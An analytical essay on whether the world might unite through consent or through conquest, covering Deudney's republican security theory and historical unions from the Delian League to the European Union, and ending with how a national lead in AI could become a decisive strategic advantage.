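# Unifying the World through AI Dominance or through Consent

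## Why mutual vulnerability is supposed to push states toward union

Republican security theory is a school of thought in international relations about which political arrangements keep people safe from violence. Its leading modern proponent is Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, who rebuilt it from writers including Aristotle, Montesquieu and the founders of the United States. "Republican" here refers to republics, not the American party. A republic in this sense is a political association in which the people are sovereign and everyone who holds power is subject to limits.

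Deudney's central claim is that modern weapons have made it too dangerous for states to live without a common authority over them. States might end this condition by binding one another by agreement, or one state might grow strong enough to end it alone. Advanced artificial intelligence has given that second, old possibility a new form, since a country with a large enough lead might be able to overpower or outclass all the others. Whether dominance by one state would meet the need Deudney describes depends on what exactly that need is.

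### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

Deudney sets out the theory in *Bounding Power* (2007), starting from a narrow idea of security as freedom from violence to the human body. People lack this security where nothing restrains those who could hurt them. In *Geopolitics as theory*, Deudney (2000) explains that the restraint can come from two places. Sometimes the material surroundings supply it by making violence scarce and slow, as when a mountain range or a wide sea protects people without any agreement. Where the surroundings don't protect them, people have to build restraints politically.

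Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above the actors, not disorder. States in anarchy trade, sign treaties and may keep the peace for decades, but no one has the authority to stop a state that decides to attack.

Hierarchy is an order in which one centre commands and the others obey. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes recommended it as the way out of anarchy. It stops the subjects from killing each other, but nothing stops the centre from killing them. John Locke objected that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Stalin's subjects, for example, did not live in anarchy, but their own government killed millions of them.

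This is why Deudney counts both conditions as threats to life and calls them fundamentally alike. He adds a third kind of order to the usual picture of a single line from too little central power to a strong state, in which the cure for anarchy is always more hierarchy. In this third order, which he calls negarchy, mutual restraints bind all members and none of them commands the rest. The "neg" refers to negative power, the power to prevent an action rather than carry one out. A government is a small negarchy if its president cannot spend without the legislature and a court can strike down the legislature's laws. Two countries that dismantle missiles under each other's inspection have created a partial one.

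### How a fixed territory gets smaller

The danger of anarchy depends on violence interdependence, which is how much violent harm actors can do to one another, given the geography between them and the weapons they have. Violence interdependence rises with how much destruction weapons can deliver and how fast they can deliver it.

Violence interdependence comes in degrees. Two peoples separated by an ocean and without ships have none. Neighbours who can raid each other's borders have a little. The kingdoms of early modern Europe had a good deal, since any of them might invade and ruin another, but an invasion took months and the victim had time to raise an army or find an ally. At the highest degree, which Deudney calls intense, each side can quickly kill a large part of the other's population and the other can do little to prevent it. He calls anarchy combined with intense violence interdependence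 a "first anarchy". It resembles Hobbes's state of nature, where anyone can kill anyone else, and Deudney holds that nobody can be secure in it.

The area over which people are that exposed to one another has grown. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney describes a "collapse of distance" as machines get faster and stronger while the planet stays the same size. He says transport speed rose by four orders of magnitude between the railway and the ballistic missile. The rise was closer to 250-fold, since a fast train of 1900 made perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and a long-range missile warhead makes about 25,000, but his point still holds. A missile can reach almost any place from almost any other in under an hour. A man on horseback covers ten or fifteen kilometres in that time, so measured by how soon an enemy can arrive, the whole Earth is now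 about as wide as a rural parish was in 1750.

People already know how to live close to dangerous neighbours, and they do not do it under anarchy. Deudney remarks that nobody sets up howitzers in the back yard to blast the neighbours. In the Theory Talks interview *Theory Talk #60*, he says that the planet's speed and interdependence make it resemble the domestic and municipal spaces in which republics grew up, so republican methods become relevant to it.

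This argument rests on what Deudney calls security materialism, the view that geography and the technology of violence determine which political arrangements can keep people safe. He compares two modes of protection. In the "real-state" mode, a central apparatus gathers armed force, mobilises it against rivals and binds its subjects without being bound by them. In the "federal-republican" mode, the parties bind each other. He hypothesises that the real-state mode works where violence is scarce and slow but fails where it is plentiful and fast, and that the reverse holds for the federal-republican mode. He therefore claims that republics became the safer form when material conditions changed, not that they are always safer.

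### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. People are safe from violence only where something restrains those able to inflict it, either physical surroundings or political institutions.
2. Under anarchy no institution has authority over everyone, so people depend on their surroundings for protection.
3. Nuclear explosives and long-range missiles have removed that protection. Violence interdependence is now intense, and it covers the planet.
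4. Worldwide anarchy is therefore a first anarchy, and people cannot be secure in it.
5. A worldwide hierarchy would end war between states by creating a power that nobody could restrain.
6. Security therefore requires a common government of the whole planet in which the members restrain one another and none commands.

Few people dispute that nuclear weapons made states more vulnerable to each other. The serious disagreement is over whether anarchy offers any restraint of its own. Deudney sorts the answers into three schools. The "repair" school treats nuclear weapons as one more military innovation, which states should handle with better strategy. The "reform" school relies on deterrence, supported by some arms control. It holds that if starting a war is suicide, fear restrains states and they need no government above them. The "revolution" school, his own, considers fear too unreliable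 to stake civilisation on, because accidents happen, leaders panic, and missiles leave them minutes to decide. Reformers and revolutionaries can agree on every fact about the weapons and still disagree about how long fear can be relied on.

The fifth premise is weaker than it looks because it compares two dangers of unknown size. Someone who thinks a nuclear war might end humanity, and that a tyranny might one day soften, could reasonably choose the tyranny. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, came close to this view. He noted that in history government has nearly always come first and the effort to reconcile it with liberty later, and he expected world government to follow the same pattern. But Deudney and most early advocates of world government feared that a world despotism, once in place, would be very hard to check. The advocates proposed many checks and balances,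 but by Deudney's account none seemed strong enough to rely on.

Deudney gets around this by distinguishing world government from a world state, a distinction he finds already in the novelist H. G. Wells. A world state would be an enlarged nation-state, with one army and one centre. Deudney proposes a much more limited union that would govern only the most destructive weapons. No member could keep nuclear weapons deployed, and no international body would take them over. The union would control the fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. He says the world's whole stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. States would keep the means to rebuild a deterrent in hardened, mutually monitored sites, so that using a nuclear weapon would take a long time. More than one authority would have to agree to its use.

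He wants the union to be confederal, with an explicit right to withdraw. This guards against despotism but weakens his solution, since each withdrawal would move the world partway back toward anarchy.

### The American union as the model case

Deudney's example of an order that was neither anarchy nor hierarchy is the United States between 1787 and 1861. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), named after the city where the constitutional convention met, he argues that the early American union was not a real state. A state is usually defined by its monopoly on legitimate violence, which the union lacked because the member states kept their own militias. The union was also not a system of independent states like Europe's, because its members had given up too much autonomy.

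After independence, the former American colonies were joined only in a loose confederation. In the Federalist papers, the essays that defended the new constitution, its supporters warned of wars between the states. Frequent war would push each state to build a standing army, and the army would endanger liberty at home. Around the same time, indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled under the retired officer Daniel Shays, and the state's militia refused to put the rebellion down. This raised the opposite worry, that government had too little power.

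The constitution divided sovereignty between the union and the states. Each state, large or small, received an equal vote in the Senate, which James Madison described as an instrument for preserving the sovereignty the states had left. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in the 1830s, thought the union was made up of twenty-four small sovereign nations. The Civil War ended this arrangement. The historian James McPherson has pointed out that Americans generally treated "the United States" as plural before 1861, and that it became singular after the war.

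So an order of this kind did last for more than seventy years, and its members entered it by agreement. It is less clear how much this shows about the planet as a whole. Fear of European powers was among the motives for union, and Deudney concedes that the Earth has no outsider to fear unless people colonise space. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the mid-twentieth century, also saw the founding as an event in the history of one nation, and so as little guide to people who do not think of themselves as one. Deudney replies that Morgenthau and those who came after him looked only at identity and overlooked the structure. Nobody can tell from a single case whether identity or structure held the union together.

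The American union also came too early to be a good test of Deudney's hypothesis. The states of 1787 had muskets and sailing ships, and under that hypothesis the real-state mode should have served them well enough. So although the union is good evidence that a negarchy can be built, it is poor evidence that extreme vulnerability leads people to build one.

### Need, forecast and consent

Three claims in this literature are easy to confuse: that states need a union, that they will form one, and that they will form it by consent. A person can hold any one of them without the others.

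The step-by-step argument supports only the claim that states need to unite, not that they will. Security materialism is about which arrangements work under given conditions, and an arrangement that would work may still never come about. Early advocates of world government agreed on the need for it but drew very different conclusions. Morgenthau thought a world state necessary but impossible until people had something like a world nationalism. James Burnham, an American political writer, proposed that the United States use its brief nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago meanwhile drafted a constitution for a liberal, democratic world federation.

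Deudney sometimes writes as though the need for union implied a forecast. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) predicts that intense worldwide violence interdependence will end either in a ruinous war or in states leaving anarchy behind and accepting some kind of world government. He has grown gloomier about which outcome is more likely. He once expected, as many people did, that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock states into a new order. In the 2016 interview, he said he was now "less confident that 'the deluge will lead to the covenant'", and that nuclear use, which he thought increasingly likely, might instead bring more arms racing and more nuclear use. He still believes, roughly, that union is necessary.

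Historically, states formed when one group won military dominance over a territory and subordinated everyone else. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have ended this process, because they make rivals easy to destroy but hard to conquer. If he is right, the world can now unite only by agreement, whatever the chances of reaching one. But his argument depends on the military technology of a period, so it could be true in 1960 and false later.

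### The record since 1945

Events have challenged the prediction that states will unite more than the claim that they need to. In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", which appeared in German as *Der Weg zum Weltstaat*, Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened: the extinction of humanity, a collapse into barbarism after a catastrophe, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. He reasoned that the quarrel between Russia and the West would drag on until Russia had a large stock of atomic bombs, and that war would follow. Russell had argued for three decades for an international authority with exclusive control of major weapons, but he also knew the obstacles to world government and spent part of 1950 lecturing on them in Australia.

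By 2000, none of the three had happened. Stefan Schubert, a researcher at Oxford, called the prediction "quite wrong" in 2021. Responding to his remark, a writer for the online magazine UnHerd offered the enduring power of conservatism as one explanation and divine providence as another. The reform school's simpler explanation is that deterrence worked. Both sides built the arsenals Russell feared, each learned that it could not win, and neither attacked.

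One of several replies from Deudney's side is that Russell's forecast was wrong, but this doesn't show that union is unnecessary. That is fair, but a claim of need would be empty if no run of peaceful years could ever count against it, so Premise 4 has to imply something about how often disaster strikes.

A better reply is that the peace was partly luck. Deudney notes that records released over recent decades show the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought. He also notes that accidents with weapons and their control systems add to the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been a steady 5 per cent a year, the probability of eighty years without one would be less than one in fifty. Russell's confidence implied about that rate, if he saw world government as the only escape. At 1 per cent a year, the probability of eighty years without nuclear war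 is about 45 per cent, which is consistent with the record. Yet that rate would still give a 63 per cent chance of war within a century. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against Russell but only weak evidence against Deudney. The real risk has surely varied, so this calculation is only a guide to what eighty years can prove.

Deudney adds that the harm from nuclear war now looks worse than it did when Russell wrote. Research from the 1970s and 1980s indicated that smoke and other by-products of burning cities could destroy much of the ozone layer and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, an effect known as "nuclear winter". A large attack might then be suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. This makes the consequences worse if anarchy fails to prevent nuclear war, but it also gives every government another reason never to start one.

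The most interesting reply is that states partly escaped anarchy by accepting restraints. They banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica, the seabed and orbit, and restricted testing. From the 1970s the two superpowers limited and then cut their missiles by treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, openly adopted the view that nuclear weapons had given humanity a common interest above class or nation, and the settlement he reached with Ronald Reagan centred on disarmament. This partial negarchy, which governments built piece by piece and by consent, seems to be the unforeseen development that Russell allowed for.

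Reformers can claim this history too, since sovereign states made the agreements with no government over them. Later events favour Deudney somewhat more. Since about 2000 the agreements have broken down, the United States has left several landmark treaties, and relations between Washington and Moscow have sunk to their worst since the darkest years of the Cold War. Critics call this the failure of arms control, while Deudney blames states for not keeping it up. He is right, but one would also expect states to fail at this when no authority upholds the restraints. He thinks the need for such measures is arguably greater than ever and the prospects are dimming.

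That leaves Deudney with an end state and no reliable way to reach it. In a review of *Bounding Power*, the Japanese political scientist Takashi Inoguchi (2008) complained that "the process by which we get to world government is not made clear", and asked how anyone could get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid. He wondered whether the United States would lead the way, and whether it would do so as Elizabeth I had, who by his account built absolute rule in England by weakening the medieval powers around her. Deudney's argument condemns a world ruled in this way but does not make one impossible. Against that possibility, he offers his judgement that no state can any longer gain that kind of military advantage on Earth.

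## Conquest, hegemony and union by consent told apart

Imposed unions are often hard to tell from agreed ones, though Inoguchi's question about Elizabeth I assumes that an observer can do so. Conquerors often sign treaties and hold votes, and free states rarely give up independence unless they feel threatened. It helps to separate four ways states come under one order.

Conquest is unification by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. In a federation under threat, states pool some of their powers because they fear an outsider more than they fear each other. Under hegemonic leadership, the other states remain formally independent, but one state is strong enough to set rules for them without governing them directly. In a negotiated union, states join without military pressure because they expect to gain something, such as trade.

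In practice, the boundaries between conquest, hegemony and union by consent are unclear, so the labels matter less than a few facts about what the parties can do to each other. The table shows what to expect in a pure case of each.

| | If a state refuses | Leaving | Do the rules bind the strongest? | Who controls the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The conqueror attacks it | Impossible without a war | No | The conqueror |
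| Federation under threat | It faces the outside enemy alone | Often forbidden, on terms the members accepted | Yes | A common government, or members and government together |
| Hegemonic leadership | It loses protection or favours | Legal, but risky if the leader objects | When the leader finds it convenient | Mostly the leader |
| Negotiated union | It carries on outside | Allowed, or governed by agreed terms | Yes | The members |

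Nearly every union involves some fear, so it matters who would do the harm if a state refused. A state that refuses to join a federation against an invader may be overrun, but by the invader rather than the federation. One way to check is to imagine that the proposing state vanished. If the danger would remain, the proposer is offering protection, and if not, it is issuing an ultimatum.

The right to leave is a weaker guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists a legal right of exit as one typical feature of a confederation, which has a weaker centre than a federation. But Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing about a plan for peace in Europe, thought it could work only if secession were illegal and the joint forces were stronger than any single state. This makes sense, because a pact will prevent few wars if members can quit just before one starts. A ban on leaving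 therefore counts against consent only if the members never agreed to it.

The plan Rousseau was criticising came from the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, who in 1713 proposed a European confederation with the right to make war on outsiders to force them in. Its founders would have joined by agreement and the latecomers by conquest, so we have to ask separately whether each member consented.

### Riker's federal bargain

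William Riker, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of why states federate. In his 1964 book on federalism, he called federation "the main alternative to empire" for bringing large areas under one government, a line quoted at the head of the chapter *Federations and the Theoretical Problem*. A leader who wants more territory can conquer it or, if too weak or unwilling to bear the burden of conquest, offer the neighbours a bargain in which they keep their own governments and give up part of their independence.

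Riker thought that the politicians who offer such a bargain must want to expand without force, usually to meet an outside danger or prepare their own aggression. Those who accept must want the same protection, or a share of the gains, enough to give up their independence. Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of student reading notes on his 1975 restatement, gives the strictest form of the claim, that every successful federation began with a significant threat, or an opportunity for aggression, that only a bigger government could deal with. According to the notes, he also predicted that the European Economic Community would not become a federation without such a threat, and he extended the prediction to a world federation.

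This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a world union by consent, since the planet has no outside enemy. The dangers all states share come largely from the unintended results of what everyone does, and Deudney thinks such dangers are poorly suited to pushing states into a union. A state far ahead in AI could become the common enemy, but the others would then be uniting against it, so their union would not include the whole world.

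In *Federalism and Democracy*, the comparative politics scholar Alfred Stepan (1999) argued against the idea that all federations begin in a bargain. He objected above all to Riker's claim that the Soviet Union did. The Red Army conquered Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and within a week of Azerbaijan accepting the "bargain", its former prime minister and the former head of its army had been put to death. Stepan calls this "putting-together" federalism, in which an undemocratic centre forces previously independent countries into one state. His examples of "coming-together" federalism, which is close to what Riker had in mind, are the United States, Switzerland and Australia.

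He adds "holding-together" federalism, in which a state that is already united hands powers down to its regions to avoid breaking up. India, Belgium and Spain did this. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, told the constituent assembly that the federation came from an act of the assembly and not from an agreement among the states. By then the government had absorbed nearly all of the 568 princely states, some of them by coercion, so few units still had much bargaining power.

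Riker's defenders can answer that the risk of secession is also a threat. But if any danger counts, the theory is hard to refute, because nearly every large country faces one.

Another objection is that Riker looked at federations and found threats behind them, when he should also have counted how many threatened states federated. Most threatened states form alliances instead. The members of NATO faced the Soviet army together for forty years and never merged. Joseph Parent argues in *Uniting States* (2011) that voluntary unions are balancing coalitions of last resort, which states form when an ordinary alliance isn't enough. On his account, the threat has to be of the right intensity, with no end in sight, and it has to fall on the partners equally. Schwartz, in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objects that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and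 Syria formed in 1958, and looks for the cause in domestic politics. The history gives this view some support. Syrian officers flew to Cairo to ask for the union, and many of its Syrian backers feared Syria's own communists at least as much as any foreign army.

Parent's condition that the threat fall equally on the partners helps distinguish consent from coercion. When one partner is much safer than the other, it can dictate the terms. In Azerbaijan the supposed partner was itself the threat, so "bargain" is the wrong word there, even though someone signed an agreement.

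### How an alliance became the Athenian empire

The Delian League shows how a union can pass from consent to coercion with no single moment when everyone notices. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, after the Greeks drove back the Persian invasion, the allies' Spartan commander, Pausanias, behaved so badly that the eastern Greeks asked Athens to lead them in 478 BC. Herodotus says the Athenians used Pausanias's arrogance as an excuse to take the leadership. Either way, the league's members shared a purpose, and Persia would have been dangerous even without Athens.

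The members of the Delian League were independent and acted on the decisions of a common congress. The congress met in the temple on the island of Delos, where the league also kept its money. Athens, the strongest member, ran the finances from the start. It decided which cities would send ships and which would pay, set the first year's tribute at 460 talents, and had Athenian officials receive it.

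Athens soon began using force against cities that refused to join the league or tried to leave it. It fought Carystus, a city on the island of Euboea, until Carystus surrendered on terms. When Naxos, a member, tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back. In Henry Dale's translation, Thucydides calls Naxos the first allied city that Athens subjugated "contrary to the agreement". Dale translates the Greek verb for what Naxos did as "revolted", but he notes that in this early period it more properly meant standing aloof from the league. The English word reflects the later Athenian view that leaving was rebellion. According to Thucydides, the next conflict, with Thasos, arose from a dispute over markets on the Thracian coast and a mine, which had nothing to do with Persia.

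Athens could do this because it had most of the ships. Many allies disliked serving far from home and arranged to pay money instead of sending ships and crews. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and when an ally later rebelled, it had neither the equipment nor the experience to fight. Thucydides blames the allies for this, but elsewhere he writes that Athens had gradually deprived them of their ships. Probably some cities chose to pay and others lost their fleets after a defeat. By the start of the great war with Sparta in 431 BC, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still supplied ships. An ally that relies on a leader's military AI today because building its own is expensive and tiresome would be making much the same exchange.

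The league's treasury moved from Delos to Athens in 454/3 BC. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian relations with Chalkis* translates a decree of 446/5 BC, or possibly 424/3, that shows what membership had come to mean. It requires the men of Chalkis, another city on Euboea, to swear that they will not revolt, "neither in word nor in deed", and that they will denounce anyone who does, pay tribute and obey the Athenian people. Any man of military age who won't swear loses his civic rights and his property.

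The Athenian council and jurors also swear not to destroy the city, and not to exile, imprison or execute people without trial. But the oath makes an exception for anything the Athenian people authorise, and it holds only while the Chalkidians obey. It therefore restrains officials but not the assembly, which held the power. Even so, Chalkis kept its own council and could hold its officials to account, with an appeal to Athens in cases of exile, death or loss of civic rights. It was better off than the island of Scyros, where the Athenians had enslaved the inhabitants and settled the land themselves.

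Mytilene, on Lesbos, was one of the last Athenian allies with a fleet when it rebelled in 428 BC. Its envoys explained to the Spartans how Athens had gained control over its allies. They were asking for help, so they had reason to make Athens look bad, and Thucydides composed the speech as we have it, but the mechanism it describes is believable. The envoys said that Athens led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first and left the strong for last, when they had nobody to turn to. The allies had votes, but there were so many voters that they could not unite to defend themselves. Athens also kept a few allies independent, partly as evidence that free cities fought on its side by choice.

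The envoys conclude that an alliance is secure only where each party is "equally afraid of the other". Deudney's negarchy needs something similar. The Delian League had a congress and a shared enemy, but its members could not stop Athens once their own fleets were gone. Sparta's looser leadership of its allies was closer to hegemony. Sparta took no tribute and made sure that friendly oligarchies governed them.

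### Prussia and the German states

Prussia used different methods on different neighbours. In June 1866, on the eve of its war with Austria, it gave Hanover, Saxony and Hesse-Kassel an ultimatum to stay neutral and accept the Prussian plan for a reformed Germany, or fight. All three refused, and Prussian troops marched in almost at once. After its victory, Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt. Saxony survived because Austria insisted on it, but it had to join the North German Confederation, which Prussia set up in 1867. Prussia conquered these states, whatever the constitution looked like afterwards.

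Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden are harder to classify. They stayed outside the new confederation but signed alliances that put their armies under Prussian command in wartime. In the 1868 elections for a parliament to manage the German customs union, voters in Bavaria and Württemberg mostly elected opponents of closer union with Prussia. France declared war in July 1870, the southern armies fought beside the Prussians, and by the end of November the southern governments had signed treaties of accession.

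In return for joining the German Empire, Bavaria kept its own railways and postal service, and its king commanded its army in peacetime. The Bavarian lower house approved the treaty by 102 votes to 48, two more than the two-thirds it needed, three days after the princes had proclaimed the empire at Versailles. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who directed the unification, also arranged secret payments to Bavaria's indebted king from the fortune Prussia had confiscated from the king of Hanover.

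A vote that close suggests that Bavaria could have refused. Nobody knows how Prussia would have responded, though Bismarck had been patient with the south before and had turned down an early approach from Baden. Yet outside the empire, Bavaria would have depended on a customs union that Prussia could cancel. Asking whether Bavaria would have been in danger without Prussia doesn't settle whether it joined freely either. France's quarrel in 1870 was with Prussia, and Bismarck had edited a telegram to provoke France, so without Prussia there would have been no war for Bavaria to fear that summer. But Napoleon III had asked for Bavarian land on the Rhine in 1866, so France was a danger to Bavaria in its own right. The southern accession looks like federation in response to a threat that the strongest member had helped to create.

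In the finished German Empire, Prussia had about three-fifths of the people but 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, so the other states could outvote it on ordinary laws. Fourteen votes were enough to block a change to the constitution, so Prussia had a veto over amendments. The Prussian king was emperor and commanded the forces in war. The constitution described the union as eternal and gave no state the right to leave. The federation included both Bavaria, which had joined by treaty, and Hanover, which Prussia had annexed.

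### Italy and its plebiscites

The votes on Italian unification were nearly unanimous. In October 1860 the mainland south, the former Kingdom of Naples, voted by about 1.3 million to 10,000 to join a united Italy under King Victor Emmanuel of Piedmont. In Sicily the result was 432,000 to 667.

Such figures are a reason for suspicion. Giuseppe Garibaldi had landed in Sicily in May with about a thousand volunteers and overthrown Bourbon rule in most of the kingdom. By the time of the vote the Piedmontese army had also crossed the border, though the Bourbon king still held the fortress of Gaeta. Voters in Naples picked up a yes or a no slip in plain view. The question was whether the people wanted Italy "one and indivisible" under Victor Emmanuel. No one had explained what would follow from a no, and nobody in charge intended to hand the country back.

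Tuscany is a better example of union by consent. Its grand duke left in April 1859 after a bloodless rising. When France and Austria agreed that summer to restore him, an elected Tuscan assembly voted to join Piedmont instead. The plebiscite of March 1860 offered a real alternative, a separate kingdom, which got about 15,000 votes against 367,000 for union. Landowners had led many of their peasants to the polls, so the margin is not a reliable measure of opinion. Tuscany nonetheless joined while the great powers were pushing it away from union.

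A plebiscite is good evidence of consent only if a no vote would have made a difference and voters could safely cast one. Piedmont and France signed the treaty that gave Nice and Savoy to France, in return for French support, before the people there voted.

A weaker unifier can also create a more centralized state, as happened in Italy. Piedmont held roughly a fifth of the new kingdom's population, far less than Prussia's share of Germany, yet Italy became a unitary state under Piedmont's constitution while Germany became a federation. One explanation is that Bismarck could bargain with governments able to raise taxes and keep order in their own territories, while the old Italian governments had mostly collapsed before anyone could negotiate with them.

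### The European Union

Of these cases, the European Union comes closest to a negotiated union. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972 and again in 1994, and Norway remained a rich neighbour that trades with the Union. Britain voted narrowly to leave in 2016 and left in 2020 after a bitter argument about money and borders, but without any threat of force. Members keep their own armies, and France keeps its nuclear weapons.

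The rules bind the strongest members, though not evenly. The Union's court rules against Germany and France as it does against small countries. But when both ran deficits above the agreed limit in 2003, the finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to penalties. In a 2015 referendum, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms for a rescue. About a week later, with the banks shut and the European Central Bank refusing to increase its emergency lending, their government accepted terms that were at least as hard. No one had threatened to invade Greece, but a state that is free to leave a union can still find it almost impossible to refuse terms while it stays.

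There is no settled name for the European Union's form of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with the confederations while noting several federal elements, and Persuasion's *Out of Many, One Europe* calls its structure quasi-confederal. Riker's forecast is hard to judge for the same reason. The student who wrote the reading notes thinks it "flat wrong", since Europe integrated faster after the Soviet threat disappeared. By Riker's own definition of federalism, in which each level of government has the final say on some matters, the student has a point, because the Union sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. But the members have kept their armies and the right to leave, and Riker thought states would give those up only out of fear.

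Threat and leadership also played a larger part in the Union's history than is apparent from its treaties. The Union developed while Soviet divisions were stationed in eastern Germany and the United States guaranteed its members' security, and Washington had encouraged European integration from the start. Western Europeans could pool coal, trade and money because the United States was providing most of their security. The European case therefore offers little evidence about whether states would agree to put their most dangerous weapons under common control.

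### One centre or many, by force or by agreement

Whether a political order begins by force or by agreement does not determine whether one centre commands it or several share power. Syria entered the United Arab Republic at its own request, but the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, insisted on a single state with himself at the head, so the two countries agreed to a hierarchy. West Germany's government divided power, yet it owed its existence to a total military defeat, after which the Western occupiers told German politicians in 1948 to draw up a federal constitution.

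The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term describes only the form of a world order, so a singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their elected representatives make the decisions. Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain many independent groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

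Bostrom describes more than one way a singleton could form. An agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular manufacturing could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Alternatively, support for a singleton could grow slowly as people came to see that separate states cannot prevent arms races and similar disasters, perhaps after a terrible war. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power could be destructive and dangerous. He adds that one set up before anyone gained a decisive lead might share the benefits more fairly than one built by the winner.

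A federation that states entered by consent could therefore be a singleton if its common institutions were strong enough. Deudney's confederal union would probably not qualify, since it would not tax or allocate territory and could not stop a member from leaving. Rousseau's version comes much closer, because members could not leave and its joint forces would be stronger than any one of them. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but his forecast leaves open whether states will join by consent, as Tuscany joined Italy, or be conquered, as Hanover was by Prussia.

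## How a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage

Prussia could absorb Hanover because it was stronger than the German states that opposed it and no outside power stepped in. A state that wanted to unite the whole world that way would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. Writers on AI call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. They usually think it would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

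This idea has influenced governments. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Policy circles in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

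### What counts as decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) when they ask whether AGI would provide such an advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest use a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which a state must be able to get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and "to sustain that position indefinitely".

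Suppose a state could defeat every rival this year but expects them to recover within a decade. It has a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition but not by Coates's. Bostrom would probably answer that a dominant state could stop the others from recovering. That may be true, but it is a further claim about how well conquerors keep what they take, and it needs its own evidence. Anyone who argues that AI would give a state a decisive advantage by Coates's definition is already assuming that the resulting order would last.

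The stricter definition can also make conquest look less likely than it is. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI probably wouldn't bring a decisive advantage, mainly because the technical conditions are so demanding. But a state could overrun its neighbours even if it couldn't keep its advantage indefinitely. Patell and Guest return to the looser meaning when they write that rivals might expect an American decisive advantage to be only temporary, which is impossible under Coates's definition. A simpler approach is to define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others combined, and to ask separately how long it would last.

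Even this looser definition is hard to apply to real cases. In 1945 the United States made roughly half the world's manufactured goods and had a monopoly on atomic bombs that lasted until 1949. But it had only about nine bombs in the summer of 1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. Burnham thought the monopoly was enough to remake the world. This was never tested, so nobody knows whether the United States had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or never had one.

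### From better AI to usable force

The case for an AI-based advantage depends on three steps. AI has to speed up AI research, that research has to produce better weapons and industry, and a military has to turn those into force it can use.

If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better AI means more and better researchers, who build still better AI. Bostrom and others call a rapid version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

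Suppose that AI does all the research, so each doubling of capability doubles the research effort. Progress then speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it requires more. For example, if the work grows 1.5 times with each doubling, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine, the third takes less than seven, and the whole infinite series would take four years. If the work instead grows 2.5 times, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last.

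Real research wouldn't follow this series exactly, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, so doubling their number doesn't double what they find out. Physical limits would also end the series at some point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the question as open, citing a sceptical analysis by the philosopher David Thorstad and a reply by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson. They also think it may matter whether the loop runs through software or through hardware, which people have to manufacture.

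The link from research to weapons is more speculative. Patell and Guest mention new offensive or defensive "wonder weapons", devastating cyber-attacks and very well-designed influence operations, but stress that these capabilities are speculative. AI could also run factories and design better robots, and the robots could build more factories and chips. That would be a second feedback loop, but it would depend on physical construction.

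Even excellent weapons usually do little until a military has enough of them, along with crews, fuel, spare parts and a plan. Germany put the first jet fighter, the Messerschmitt 262, into combat in 1944 and built about 1,400 of them. It was much faster than anything the Allies flew, but Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and most of the jets never fought. The atomic bomb was an exception because two were enough to affect the course of a war, but the United States needed three years and a vast new industry to make them. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader in AI would also have to stop or survive retaliation.

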